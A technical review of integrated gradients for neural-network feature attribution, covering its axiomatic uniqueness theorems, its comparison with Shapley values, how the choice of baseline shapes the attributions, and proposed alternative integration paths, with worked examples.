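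Affine scale invariance, an axiom about units, does rule out the example path. It requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the network changes to match. If we measure x₂ in units half the size, the input (1, ½) becomes (1, 1), the example path becomes straight, and the attributions change from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.25), although the model is the same.

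Affine scale invariance lets us choose units in which every feature that changes goes from 0 to 1. These features then have equal values at both ends, so symmetry preservation applies to every pair and requires them to stay equal along the whole path. The path is therefore a diagonal, which becomes the straight line from x′ to x in the original units. Among methods that use a monotone path, only integrated gradients satisfies both axioms.

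### Four sets of axioms that leave only integrated gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the conditions in any one row of the following table are enough to single out integrated gradients. "Networks" includes those with ReLU and max layers, wherever integrated gradients exists. Analytic functions are those that equal their Taylor series near every point.

| Theorem | Axioms | Applies to |
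|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance, and the use of a single path | Networks |
| 9 | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Networks |
| 10 and 11 | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (for networks with kinks, also non-decreasing positivity, or a version of symmetric monotonicity that allows for kinks) | Analytic functions, networks |
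| 12 | The monomial rule and continuity of Taylor approximations | Analytic functions |

Affine scale invariance is the most convincing of the additional axioms. The explanation of a prediction should not depend on whether a programmer stores pixel values from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. The same goes for word embeddings, since we can double one coordinate of every embedding and halve the weights that multiply it without changing the model's output.

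Embeddings arguably need more than this, because their coordinate axes are arbitrary as well as their units. Apollo Research proposes an axiom for hidden layers: if the coordinates are rotated so that the whole activation vector lies along one axis, that coordinate should receive the entire attribution. The straight line has this property because the other coordinates stay at zero along it. Along a curved path they change and can receive some of the attribution. The argument relies on Friedman's theorem without the repair, so it also needs non-decreasing positivity. It has little force for pixels, because there is no reason to rotate their coordinate axes.

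Proportionality requires that when a function depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. The idea comes from pooled investments, where someone who puts in twice as much should get twice the return. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that at first glance it makes more sense for investments than for machine learning. No useful image classifier depends only on total brightness, and adding up the coordinates of an embedding is meaningless.

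Proportionality is more plausible when combined with affine scale invariance, which lets us rescale each feature by its weight. It then applies to any function of a weighted sum, including any single-unit network. If a unit computes σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution must be proportional to wᵢxᵢ, as in a linear model. That is a reasonable rule for one unit, but it is less obvious that it should determine the attributions for a network with millions of units.

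Symmetric monotonicity compares features by their attribution per unit of change, Aᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If model G is at least as steep in feature j as model F is in feature i at every point between the baseline and the input, then feature j in G must get at least as much attribution per unit as feature i in F. This is attractive for pixels, because if a network responds more steeply to one pixel than to another everywhere, the first should get more credit per unit of brightness. The comparison has little intuitive support for embedding coordinates, which have no common unit. The axiom also gives zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets nothing even if the network relies on its being black.

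The monomial rule applies to products of powers such as (x₁ − x′₁)^m₁ · (x₂ − x′₂)^m₂, and requires that feature i receive the fraction mᵢ/|m| of the total, where |m| is the sum of the exponents. Integrated gradients satisfies this rule because each difference is proportional to α along the straight line. Differentiating with respect to feature i gives a factor of mᵢ and leaves α^(|m|−1), whose integral from 0 to 1 is 1/|m|. The continuity condition extends the rule from polynomials to other functions by requiring the attributions of a function's Taylor approximations to converge to those of the function itself.

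This is the least persuasive of the four routes, because anyone who accepts the monomial rule has more or less accepted integrated gradients. People have no intuitions about the exponent of a pixel that would help them judge the rule. The Taylor series also has to converge all the way to the input. The series around 0 for the smooth function 1/(1 + x²) diverges for x greater than 1, so the theorem covers fewer functions than its statement suggests.

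Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, call the completeness and dummy axioms "overly restrictive" and keep only linearity. They prove that if a method satisfies all three axioms, its attribution for a smooth function f is ∇f(x₀) · (x − x′), multiplied feature by feature, plus a remainder, where x₀ is any chosen point. If the method is also stable, meaning that a small change in the function's values causes only a small change in the attributions, the remainder is at most L·d·M/2, where L measures the stability, d is the number of features and M is the function's greatest curvature. They conclude that such methods resemble gradient × input and may share its faults.

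The conclusion is too strong for two reasons. First, the bound grows with the number of features, so for an image classifier with 150,528 inputs it allows a very large remainder unless the network is almost linear. Second, integrated gradients does not meet the stability condition, which is a fault in the method but also means that the theorem does not apply to it. For example, the function ε·sin((x₁ − x₂)/ε) never exceeds ε in size, but along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) its slopes in x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1, so adding it to a network changes the attributions by (1, −1) however small ε is.

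Giving up the dummy axiom also has a drawback, because a feature that the network ignores can then receive a nonzero share. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose a framework whose simplest version shows this for two features between 0 and 1. The share of x₁ is the average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ takes every possible value. If the network ignores x₁, this share equals the network's average output, which is usually not zero.

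### Integrated gradients against the Shapley value

Only the first row of the table requires a single path, and that requirement excludes a serious rival. The Shapley value comes from games with a finite number of players, in which each group S earns a payoff v(S). The value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all the groups without i. Put more simply, the players arrive one by one, and we record how much the payoff rises when player i arrives, then average over all n! possible orders. For a network, v(S) is the output when the features in S have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. Each order of arrival is then a monotone path that changes one feature at a time, and the Shapley value is the average of n! such path methods.

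For finite games, *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) includes a proof that only the Shapley value satisfies dummy, linearity, efficiency (the counterpart of completeness) and anonymity (the counterpart of symmetry). A player in such a game is either in or out, but a pixel can also take any value in between. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that infinitely many methods satisfy these axioms in this continuous setting. For example, any weighted average of integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfies them.

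The Shapley value also satisfies affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity, so in the first row of the table, only the requirement to use a single path rules it out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify that requirement by the amount of computation needed, which is a practical reason unrelated to fairness.

Computing the Shapley value exactly is impractical for an image, because it averages over every order in which the pixels can be switched from the baseline to the photograph. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels, and 10,000! is a number with 35,660 digits. Many orders share the same intermediate groups, but *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) puts the number of differences still needed at n·2^(n−1) for n pixels. Sampling a few orders at random is possible, but Sundararajan and colleagues note that each order takes n calls to the network, whereas they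 run integrated gradients with 20 to 300 calls in total. They also suspect that the Shapley value's intermediate inputs, which mix pixels from the photograph and the baseline, may be unlike anything the network saw in training.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value often give the same attributions. If a function is a sum of products in which no feature has an exponent above 1 (after subtracting the baseline), the monomial rule and the Shapley value both give every feature in a product the same share. For these functions, integrated gradients computes Shapley values with little computation, and *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* uses it to approximate Shapley values for other functions.

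Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree. Let F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller feature, so it determines the output and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can change. In either order, the first change has no effect because the other feature is still 0, and the second raises the output to 1, so the average is (½, ½).

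A kitchen with one bun and three patties can make one burger if each burger needs one of each. Integrated gradients increases both supplies together in a fixed ratio, so buns always limit the number of burgers and patties get no credit. The Shapley value treats each ingredient as either fully there or missing. The kitchen can't make a burger without both, so they share the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

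The same function exposes a weakness of integrated gradients. With x₂ fixed at 1, integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 0.9 at x₁ = 0.9, but a share of 0 at x₁ = 1.1, where x₂ limits the output. The attributions jump although the output changes only from 0.9 to 1. Raising x₁ can never lower the output, yet here it removes all of x₁'s credit, which violates a property economists call demand monotonicity. The Shapley value instead changes smoothly from (0.45, 0.45) to (0.5, 0.5). *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists demand monotonicity among the axioms that the Shapley value satisfies, and lists proportionality in its place for integrated gradients.

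The Shapley value, however, violates both proportionality and symmetric monotonicity, as the telephone bill shows. The Aumann–Shapley rule split the $68 in proportion to the departments' 400 and 600 minutes. The smaller department would add $40 to the bill if it joined first, but only $8 if it joined after the larger department, which would pay $60 alone. Its Shapley share is the average of the two, $24, and the larger department pays the remaining $44. The smaller department therefore pays 6 cents a minute and the larger one 7.3 cents, although the telephone company does not distinguish between their minutes.

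Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method. They point out that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property, and say the same may be true of attribution. They think the axioms particular to integrated gradients indicate the contexts where it is preferable, and they expect other contexts to require properties it lacks.

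## How does the choice of baseline change the result?

The axioms constrain how a method divides the change in output from a given baseline, but they do not determine which baseline to use. For F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, several baselines have an output of 0, and integrated gradients gives different attributions for each.

With the baseline (0, 0), both features equal α along the path, so each slope averages 1/2. Each feature moves by 1, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2). With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ doesn't move, so its attribution is 0 and the attribution for x₂ is 1. With the baseline (−1, 0), x₁ moves from −1 to 1 while x₂ moves from 0 to 1. The slope for x₁ is x₂, which averages 1/2, and x₁ moves by 2, so the attribution for x₁ is 1. The slope for x₂ is x₁, which averages 0, so the attribution for x₂ is 0.

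| Baseline | Output at baseline | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−3, 0) | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Sarpong and Commey use the first two rows to show that two attributions can disagree without either being wrong. In general, the baseline (t, 0) gives shares of (1 − t)/2 and (1 + t)/2, so we can get any split by choosing t. Requiring the baseline to score zero is therefore not enough to determine which baseline to use.

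### Features that equal their baseline

Integrated gradients always gives zero attribution to a feature that equals its baseline value, because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird. With a black baseline, fully black plumage gets zero attribution, even if it is what identifies the bird. By completeness, the whole change in score is then attributed to the beak, the sky and anything else that isn't black.

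A two-pixel picture can show the problem. Let b be the brightness of the bird and s the brightness of the sky, both between 0 and 1, and let the score for "blackbird" be F = (1 − b)·s. The input is a black bird against a white sky (b = 0, s = 1), so F = 1.

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Share of bird pixel | Share of sky pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over black and white | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
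| Mid-grey | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Average over uniform random noise | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The score depends on there being both a dark bird and a bright sky, but a black baseline attributes all of it to the sky and a white baseline attributes all of it to the bird. A mid-grey baseline attributes some to each, but the grey image itself scores 1/4 of the output, so the attributions add up to only the remaining 3/4.

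### The original advice and its limits

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, so that the attributions roughly add up to the output. They also recommend that the baseline contain no signal, so that any pattern in the attributions comes from the input. They add this second condition because an adversarial image, one altered very slightly to make the network misread it, can meet the first. A picture of another object could score zero for the label in question, but the attributions would partly reflect that object.

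These precautions are sensible, but a black image and a white image can both meet them, as in the blackbird example, and still give opposite attributions.

Text has no obvious counterpart to a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors. This supports treating zero as neutral, but no actual word has that embedding, so the network may not behave sensibly there.

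The near-zero rule also assumes that a score of zero means "nothing here", which isn't true of every network. The preprint *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) discusses DETR, a network that detects objects and outputs a class score and box coordinates for each one. DETR outputs boxes even for a completely black image. A coordinate of zero is the edge of the picture, and finding an input that produces it would be very hard. Cui and Fan propose choosing the baseline from the input alone and explaining the difference between the two outputs, whatever the baseline output is. This is consistent with completeness, which doesn't require the baseline score to be zero.

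Cui and Fan also point out a problem with attributing the output to a hidden layer. Several popular methods implicitly compare the layer's activations with zeros, but there may be no image that produces all-zero activations. They instead run the black image through the network and use the layer's resulting activations as the baseline.

Their experiments do not help with choosing between baselines, however, because every test of their method uses the all-zero image. The error they report is also the completeness gap, which exact integration would close from any baseline. On 1,194 photographs from the COCO dataset, this error in the class probability was 0.98 for a method that uses a single gradient, 0.27 for integrated gradients on an earlier layer and 0.03 for integrated gradients on a later one.

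Cui and Fan prefer the all-zero baseline for explaining a whole image because they think it matches how both people and models perceive pictures. But the colour that zero represents depends on the preprocessing. Higgs and colleagues note that once the inputs are standardised, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, zero represents the mean. A programmer who passes zeros as the baseline to an image classifier with standardised inputs is therefore using a grey image, perhaps without realising it. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because it keeps the attributions the same after a change of units only if the baseline is converted too.

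### Different baselines, different questions

In a 2023 climate study described by Higgs and colleagues, Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict the global mean temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. With a map of zeros as the baseline, the attributions explain why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they are spread broadly across the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlight land and the midlatitude oceans. With the map for 2025, they explain why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler than that year, and they are small everywhere. All three comparisons are reasonable, but a reader who saw one of the attribution maps without its baseline could easily mistake which comparison it explains.

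Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee examined fixed and random baselines for images in the online journal Distill in 2020, including blurred images, Gaussian noise and uniform noise. The weaknesses in the table mostly follow from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

| Baseline | What the attributions explain | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Why the photograph scores differently from darkness | Black pixels get zero |
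| Black and white images, averaged | Why it scores differently from two blank images | Mid-grey pixels get zero if the network is linear |
| Blurred copy of the photograph | What the fine detail adds | Flat areas, which blurring doesn't change, get zero |
| Random noise | Why it scores differently from static | One noise image gives an arbitrary result, so it takes several |
| Mean of the dataset | Why it scores differently from the average picture | The average picture may resemble no real one |
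| Image of a chosen class | Why it scores differently from that example | Another example of the class may give another answer |
| Many training images, averaged | Why its score differs from the average score | The result depends on the dataset |

The second row shows that averaging does not entirely remove the missing-feature problem. In a linear model with weight w, a pixel of brightness x gets wx from a black baseline and w(x − 1) from a white one, which average to w(x − 1/2), the same as a mid-grey baseline would give. Averaging over baselines differs from using the average baseline only to the extent that the network is nonlinear.

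Choosing a baseline from a particular class means deliberately setting aside the rule that the baseline should score near zero. Suppose a network grades retinal scans for disease. With a healthy scan as the baseline, the attributions explain why this patient's grade differs from a healthy one. This is closer to what a doctor wants to know than the difference from a black image. If the baseline is a diseased scan instead, its score will be high, and large positive and negative attributions may cancel out, leaving a sum near zero.

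### Averaging over many baselines

Erion and colleagues (2021) object that black and white images are unlike the data on which the network was trained. Their method, expected gradients, draws baselines from the training data and averages the integrated gradients over them. If D is the distribution of baselines, feature i gets

EGᵢ = 𝔼[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))]

where the expectation 𝔼 is over baselines x′ drawn from D and over α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In practice, one draws a baseline and a value of α at random, evaluates the product, and repeats. (Erion and colleagues also use the method during training, where its cost matters more.)

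Completeness survives in a modified form. For each baseline, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). Averaging both sides over the baselines gives

Σᵢ EGᵢ = F(x) − 𝔼[F(x′)]

so the total is now the output minus the mean output over the baselines. The noise row of the blackbird table is an instance of this, with a total of 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

The mean output can be far from zero. If a classifier has two equally common classes and its probabilities are accurate on average, the mean probability of either class is about 0.5, so the attributions for a prediction of 0.9 add up to only about 0.4. With a thousand equally common classes, the mean is about 0.001, and the attributions add up to nearly the whole output.

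Averaging attributions over real baseline images is also safer than averaging the images into a single baseline. If half the pictures in the blackbird dataset are all black and half are all white, every picture scores 0, but their mean is mid-grey, which scores 1/4. The mean baseline would subtract 1/4, a score that no picture in the dataset gets, while expected gradients subtracts the correct mean score of 0.

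Zero is a poor baseline for representing absence in brain scans, because a resting brain is still active. In *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, Lelièvre and Chen (2024) trained a network to predict a picture's contrast from a viewer's brain activity, and drew their baselines from the other scans in the dataset. They used 32 baselines with 32 steps each, or 1,024 gradient evaluations per scan.

To find which brain areas mattered across the whole dataset, they combined the attributions for individual scans into a summary that adds up to the correlation between the predictions and the true values, which was 0.56 for contrast. The summary weights each scan's attributions by how far its true value is above or below the mean. These weights average zero, so the mean output of the baselines doesn't affect the total. The baselines still affect how the 0.56 is divided among brain areas.

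Expected gradients requires choosing a distribution of baselines instead of a single baseline image. It also needs a new version of symmetry preservation, since two pixels that play the same role in the network can still receive different attributions if one is usually brighter in the training images. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the axioms to such methods, but the extended axioms don't determine which distribution to use, just as the original axioms don't determine which baseline to use.

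### The Lorenz-63 study

Higgs and colleagues tested attribution on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations from 1963. Its state is three numbers, x, y and z, which move around a butterfly shape, circling one wing for a while before crossing to the other. They simulated 200,000 small time steps and trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 25 steps ahead. The network predicted held-out data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9999.

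With the mean state as the baseline, the attributions were roughly symmetric between the two wings and small near the centre, and y was the most important variable. With an extreme state at the left edge of the left wing as the baseline, the symmetry disappeared, and importance was close to zero near that edge and grew towards the centre and the right wing. The network and the method were the same both times, so a variable can look important merely because its value is far from the baseline. The (−1, 0) row of the x₁x₂ table shows the same effect, since x₁ moves twice as far from its baseline value as x₂ does and receives all the attribution.

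The comparison consists of plots and does not measure how much the attributions changed. Higgs and colleagues also warn that a mean state may be physically impossible, as is common in systems with many variables, and that a network trained on realistic states may behave oddly when given one. The concern is reasonable, but they say nobody has yet quantified the distortion in realistic Earth system models.

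When the reference states were close to the state being explained, Shapley values gave a pattern similar to that of the plain gradient. This makes sense because comparing a state with its near neighbours measures the effect of small changes, as the gradient does.

To derive reference attributions from the equations, Higgs and colleagues put the exact derivatives of the true system into the attribution formulas in place of the network's, and compared the results at 500 points. Leaving out one variant of relevance propagation, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the physical version of the same kind of method. With the physical version of the other kind, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. (The two kinds are methods with a baseline that the user picks, such as integrated gradients, and methods with a built-in one, such as gradient × input.)

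This is good evidence that the network had learned much of the physics, although the agreement was worst on the wings, where its forecasts were best. The agreement is not evidence for the mean baseline, because the physical version of integrated gradients also starts from a baseline, and knowing the true equations does not show which baseline is correct.

### Declaring a baseline or automating the choice

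Higgs and colleagues conclude that the scientific question should determine the baseline and that researchers should report it with every attribution. Sarpong and Commey reach a similar view from a survey of 105 works. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions, under which researchers would state the assumptions behind their results, including the reference point. Readers could then see which comparison they are looking at, although the checklist can't ensure that the baseline is suitable.

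Alternatively, a rule can pick the baseline without human judgement. This helps because a researcher who is free to choose could keep trying baselines until the heatmap looks right, and many users have no particular comparison in mind. Lelièvre and Chen favour baselines drawn at random from the dataset, partly because this method is so general.

But each rule requires another choice. One could use the closest input with a score of zero, but for x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie for closest and give opposite attributions. For an image network, the closest such input might well be an adversarial image, which the 2017 advice was meant to exclude. Drawing baselines from the training data avoids both problems but makes the explanation depend on who collected the data. If a hospital's scans come mostly from sick patients, the attributions explain why a patient differs from other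 sick patients, which may not be what the doctor assumes.

The case for declaring the baseline is therefore stronger. A default such as expected gradients is useful when nobody has a better comparison in mind, provided that the report names the dataset. But expected gradients makes only the starting point realistic, and points along the path may still be unrealistic. The midpoint between two real photographs looks like a double exposure, and Higgs and colleagues note that a straight line between two physically possible states can pass through states with no physical meaning.

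## Does a path other than the straight line give better attributions?

Even with a realistic baseline, the straight line passes through inputs unlike any the network saw in training, and the gradients there may have little to do with how the network handles photographs. The other complaint about the straight line is that its attribution maps look noisy. In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) observe that pixels with strongly positive and strongly negative attributions are often side by side, even where the picture is almost uniform.

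Completeness does not prevent this, because opposite errors cancel in the sum, as do the shares of 1 and −1 from the ripple ε·sin((x₁ − x₂)/ε). Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, blame the straight line for bringing in broad shapes, fine textures and noise at the same rate, although networks are very sensitive to fine detail. Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, blame saturation. Where the output is flat, the gradients hold little information about why it rose, but the integral still includes their fluctuations.

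If a network reacts erratically to single pixels, a faithful attribution map of it may be noisy too. A cleaner map is therefore not enough to show that a new path is better.

### Paths fixed in advance

Blur IG, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan introduced in 2020, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and sharpens it step by step. At each step, it multiplies the change in each pixel by the gradient for that pixel, then sums these products over all the steps to get the pixel's share of the score. Sarpong and Commey object that the result is no longer additive in the original pixels. This seems mistaken, since a blurred picture has the same pixels as a sharp one. By the gradient theorem, the shares add up to the photograph's score minus the blurred copy's.

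Spectral IG uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a grid of numbers as a sum of patterns. Each pattern is a column times a row, scaled by a singular value σᵢ that measures the pattern's strength. In natural images, the strong patterns tend to be broad shapes, and the weak ones tend to be fine texture and noise.

The method first subtracts the baseline from the photograph, decomposes the difference in each colour channel, and sorts the patterns from strongest to weakest. Pattern i starts to fade in at

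sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is complete at sᵢ + ω, where the path runs from 0 to 1 and Kim and colleagues set ω to 0.4. The strongest pattern therefore fades in between 0 and 0.4, one half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest between about 0.6 and 1. At each of 200 steps, the method rebuilds the picture from the patterns present so far and multiplies the gradient by the change in each pixel. With ω = 1, every pattern fades in at the same rate and the path is the straight line again.

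Spectral IG's path depends on the two images but not on the network, so the method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Kim and colleagues also claim that it "preserves IG's full axiomatic guarantees", but it does not preserve symmetry as defined in 2017, which concerns two interchangeable pixels. There is a counterexample with only four pixels. Kim and colleagues instead prove that if flipping or rotating the whole image never changes the network's output, then flipping or rotating the input flips or rotates the attribution map in the same way.

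Suppose a 2×2 image has three white pixels (1) and a black one (0) at the bottom right, and the baseline is black. The strongest pattern alone gives 1.17 at the top left, 0.72 at the top right and bottom left, and 0.45 at the bottom right. Adding the second pattern brings all four pixels to their actual values. Suppose also that the score is the product of the two top pixels. These pixels are interchangeable and have the same values at both ends of the path, so they should get ½ each. But if the path adds the second pattern only after the first is complete, the top left pixel gets 0.28 and the top right one gets 0.72.

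The path also isn't monotone, because the black pixel brightens and then darkens again. If the score is the product of the top right and bottom right pixels, brightening either one never lowers it, yet the bottom right pixel gets an attribution of −0.22. This negative attribution violates non-decreasing positivity, the axiom Lundstrom and colleagues added to repair the uniqueness theorem.

### Paths steered by the network

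Guided IG, from 2021, uses the network's gradients to decide which pixels to change first:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, pick the tenth with the smallest partial derivatives (ignoring sign) and move them towards those values.
3. Multiply each pixel's movement by its partial derivative and add the product to its share.
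4. Compute the gradient at the new picture and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

Pixels with steep gradients thus wait while the rest of the picture takes shape. (Sarpong and Commey describe the opposite order, steepest first, but Schut and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both describe the order given here.)

Choosing the path this way breaks linearity. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0), the input is (1, 1), and the path always moves the feature with the smaller slope. For F = x₁x₂ + x₁, the slopes at the baseline are 1 and 0, so x₂ moves first and the attributions are (2, 0). For G = 2x₂, the attributions are (0, 2) on any path. Linearity therefore requires (2, 2) for F + G. But the slopes of F + G at the baseline are 1 and 2, so x₁ moves first and the attributions are (1, 3).

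The same thing generally happens when the path depends on the network. Along one fixed path, the shares for F + G are the sums of the shares for F and G, because derivatives add. If each function has its own path, the three sets of shares come from different integrals and need not add up this way. Completeness still holds, because the gradient theorem only requires the path to run from the baseline to the input. In the example, the shares (1, 3) still add up to 4. Losing this additivity matters for ensembles, because a developer who averages the outputs of several networks can no longer average their attributions to get the ensemble's.

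Guided IG's path is monotone, so the method satisfies non-decreasing positivity. Whether it preserves symmetry depends on how it handles ties, although Sarpong and Commey say that it loses this property. Two interchangeable pixels with equal values have equal partial derivatives, so they stay equal along the whole path if the method always moves tied pixels together.

### Paths near the data, and a path through the predictions

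Some methods try to keep the intermediate pictures realistic with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short code and turns the code back into an image. Enhanced IG encodes the baseline and the photograph, moves in a straight line between the two codes, decodes each intermediate code into a picture, and takes the classifier's gradient at that picture. Manifold IG replaces the straight line with a geodesic, the shortest path when distance accounts for how the decoder stretches the space of codes.

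Neither path depends on the classifier, so linearity still holds. Completeness holds between the path's endpoints, but if the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the photograph exactly, the path ends at a slightly different picture. The attributions also depend on who trained the autoencoder and on what data.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) note in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* that Guided IG's intermediate pictures also stop resembling the data, so they combine Guided IG with the idea of keeping the path close to the data. Kim, Lee and Choi (2026) propose Diffusion Integrated Gradients, which trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to generate whole paths. The training examples are random paths from a stick-breaking process, which divides a length of 1 into random pieces. A user can guide the sampling towards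 paths with a desired property. If the guidance uses the classifier, linearity fails, as it does for Guided IG.

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) use no baseline image in *FRInGe*. Their path starts at the photograph and heads toward a uniform prediction, where each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a probability of 0.001. They plan the route between the starting and target probabilities. The square roots of each set of probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, and the route is the shortest arc between the two points. With two classes, for example, the midpoint of the route from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.72, 0.28).

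FRInGe then solves a system of equations to find a small change to the image that would bring the predictions to the next point on the route. The system balances progress along the route against the size of the change, measured mainly by its effect on the predictions. Two extra terms favour smooth changes and smooth images. As the image changes, FRInGe multiplies the gradient of the logit by the movement of each pixel, and it reverses the sign at the end because the path runs backwards.

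The path may stop before it reaches an image on which the model is undecided, and the attributions then explain the difference between the photograph and the image where the path ended. Even relative to that endpoint, the sum of the attributions differed from the correct total by an average of 42% on ResNet-50, though by only 1% on ResNet-18. The baseline is also an image nobody chose, so a reader would need to see it to know what the photograph is being compared with.

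### Keeping the line and changing the weights

Integrated gradients gives every point on the line equal weight. According to the package description on PyPI (2026), the Python software index, integrated decision gradients is meant to concentrate the attribution where the model makes its decision. It multiplies the gradient at each point by the rate at which the output is rising there, so stretches where the output is flat contribute nothing.

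For the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the output rises at rate 2 in the first half of the path and then stays constant. The attribution is 2, but the output changes by only 1, so completeness fails. Linearity also fails, because doubling the network's output quadruples the attributions.

A different kind of reweighting preserves the sum of the attributions. *Important Direction Gradient Integration* (2023), or IDGI, divides the change in output at each step among the features. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) treats IDGI and integrated gradients as members of one family. Integrated gradients divides each change roughly in proportion to the partial derivatives, and IDGI divides it in proportion to their squares. The fractions at each step add up to 1, so completeness holds for any number of steps.

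IDGI's squared gradients give odd results even for a linear model. For F = x₁ + 2x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), any path method gives (1, 2), but IDGI gives (0.6, 2.4). If the input is (1, 0), IDGI gives x₂ a share of 0.8, although x₂ never changed and x₁ caused the whole change in output. IDGI can therefore give a black pixel credit against a black baseline, but that credit doesn't reflect any contribution by the pixel to the change in output.

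Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, pick a baseline at random on the line between x′ and x, compute integrated gradients from there, and average over the random choices. A baseline at position s contributes only the gradients beyond s, so the gradient at α counts whenever s is less than α. If G(α) is the probability of that, the average is

PSIGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ G(α) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

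This is a weighted form of integrated gradients, and it needs no random sampling. If all positions are equally likely, the weight is simply α. Linearity, dummy, symmetry preservation and implementation invariance survive, but the shares fall short of F(x) − F(x′) by

R = 𝔼[F(x′ + s(x − x′))] − F(x′)

which is the average output along the line minus the output at the baseline.

This shortfall is large when the network saturates, because the weight α is greatest near the input, where the output is flat. The saturated function gets an attribution of 1/4 instead of 1. If the score rises steadily from 0 over the first fifth of the path and then stays flat, roughly as it did for most photographs in the 2016 tests, path-sampled IG keeps only a tenth of the total. Integrated decision gradients puts the weight near the baseline instead, so the two methods are unlikely to both emphasize the useful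 gradients.

Kamalov and colleagues prove that with equally likely positions, their method cuts the variance due to gradient noise to one third, assuming the noise at each point is independent of the noise everywhere else. But it also shrinks the attributions. If the true gradient is constant along the path, they fall to half their size, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 1/√3 of its original value, or about 0.58, so noise makes up more of the result. The experiments add artificial noise to the gradients of three functions of three variables and recover the predicted variance ratio of about one third, but they don't address the shrinkage.

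### Changing groups of features in random order

Researchers have also proposed SmoothGrad and XRAI to clean up the maps. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph many times and averages the resulting maps. XRAI adds up the attributions within regions of the image and ranks the regions. Schut and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that XRAI, or Guided IG combined with SmoothGrad, satisfies the axioms of integrated gradients. The example above shows that Guided IG on its own violates linearity.

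Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley puts the features in a random order, divides that order into groups, and moves the groups one after another from the baseline to the input. Features in the same group move together in a straight line. The attribution is the average over all orders. If each group has one feature, this is the Shapley value, and if one group has all the features, it is integrated gradients. For F = x₁²x₂ at (2, 3), the Shapley value attributes 6 to each feature, while integrated gradients attributes 8 to x₁ and 4 to x₂.

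Schut and colleagues prove that every group size satisfies the six axioms of the 2017 paper, as well as non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance. No other method in this section has been shown to satisfy as many axioms, but we can't use these eight to choose a group size because they hold for all of them.

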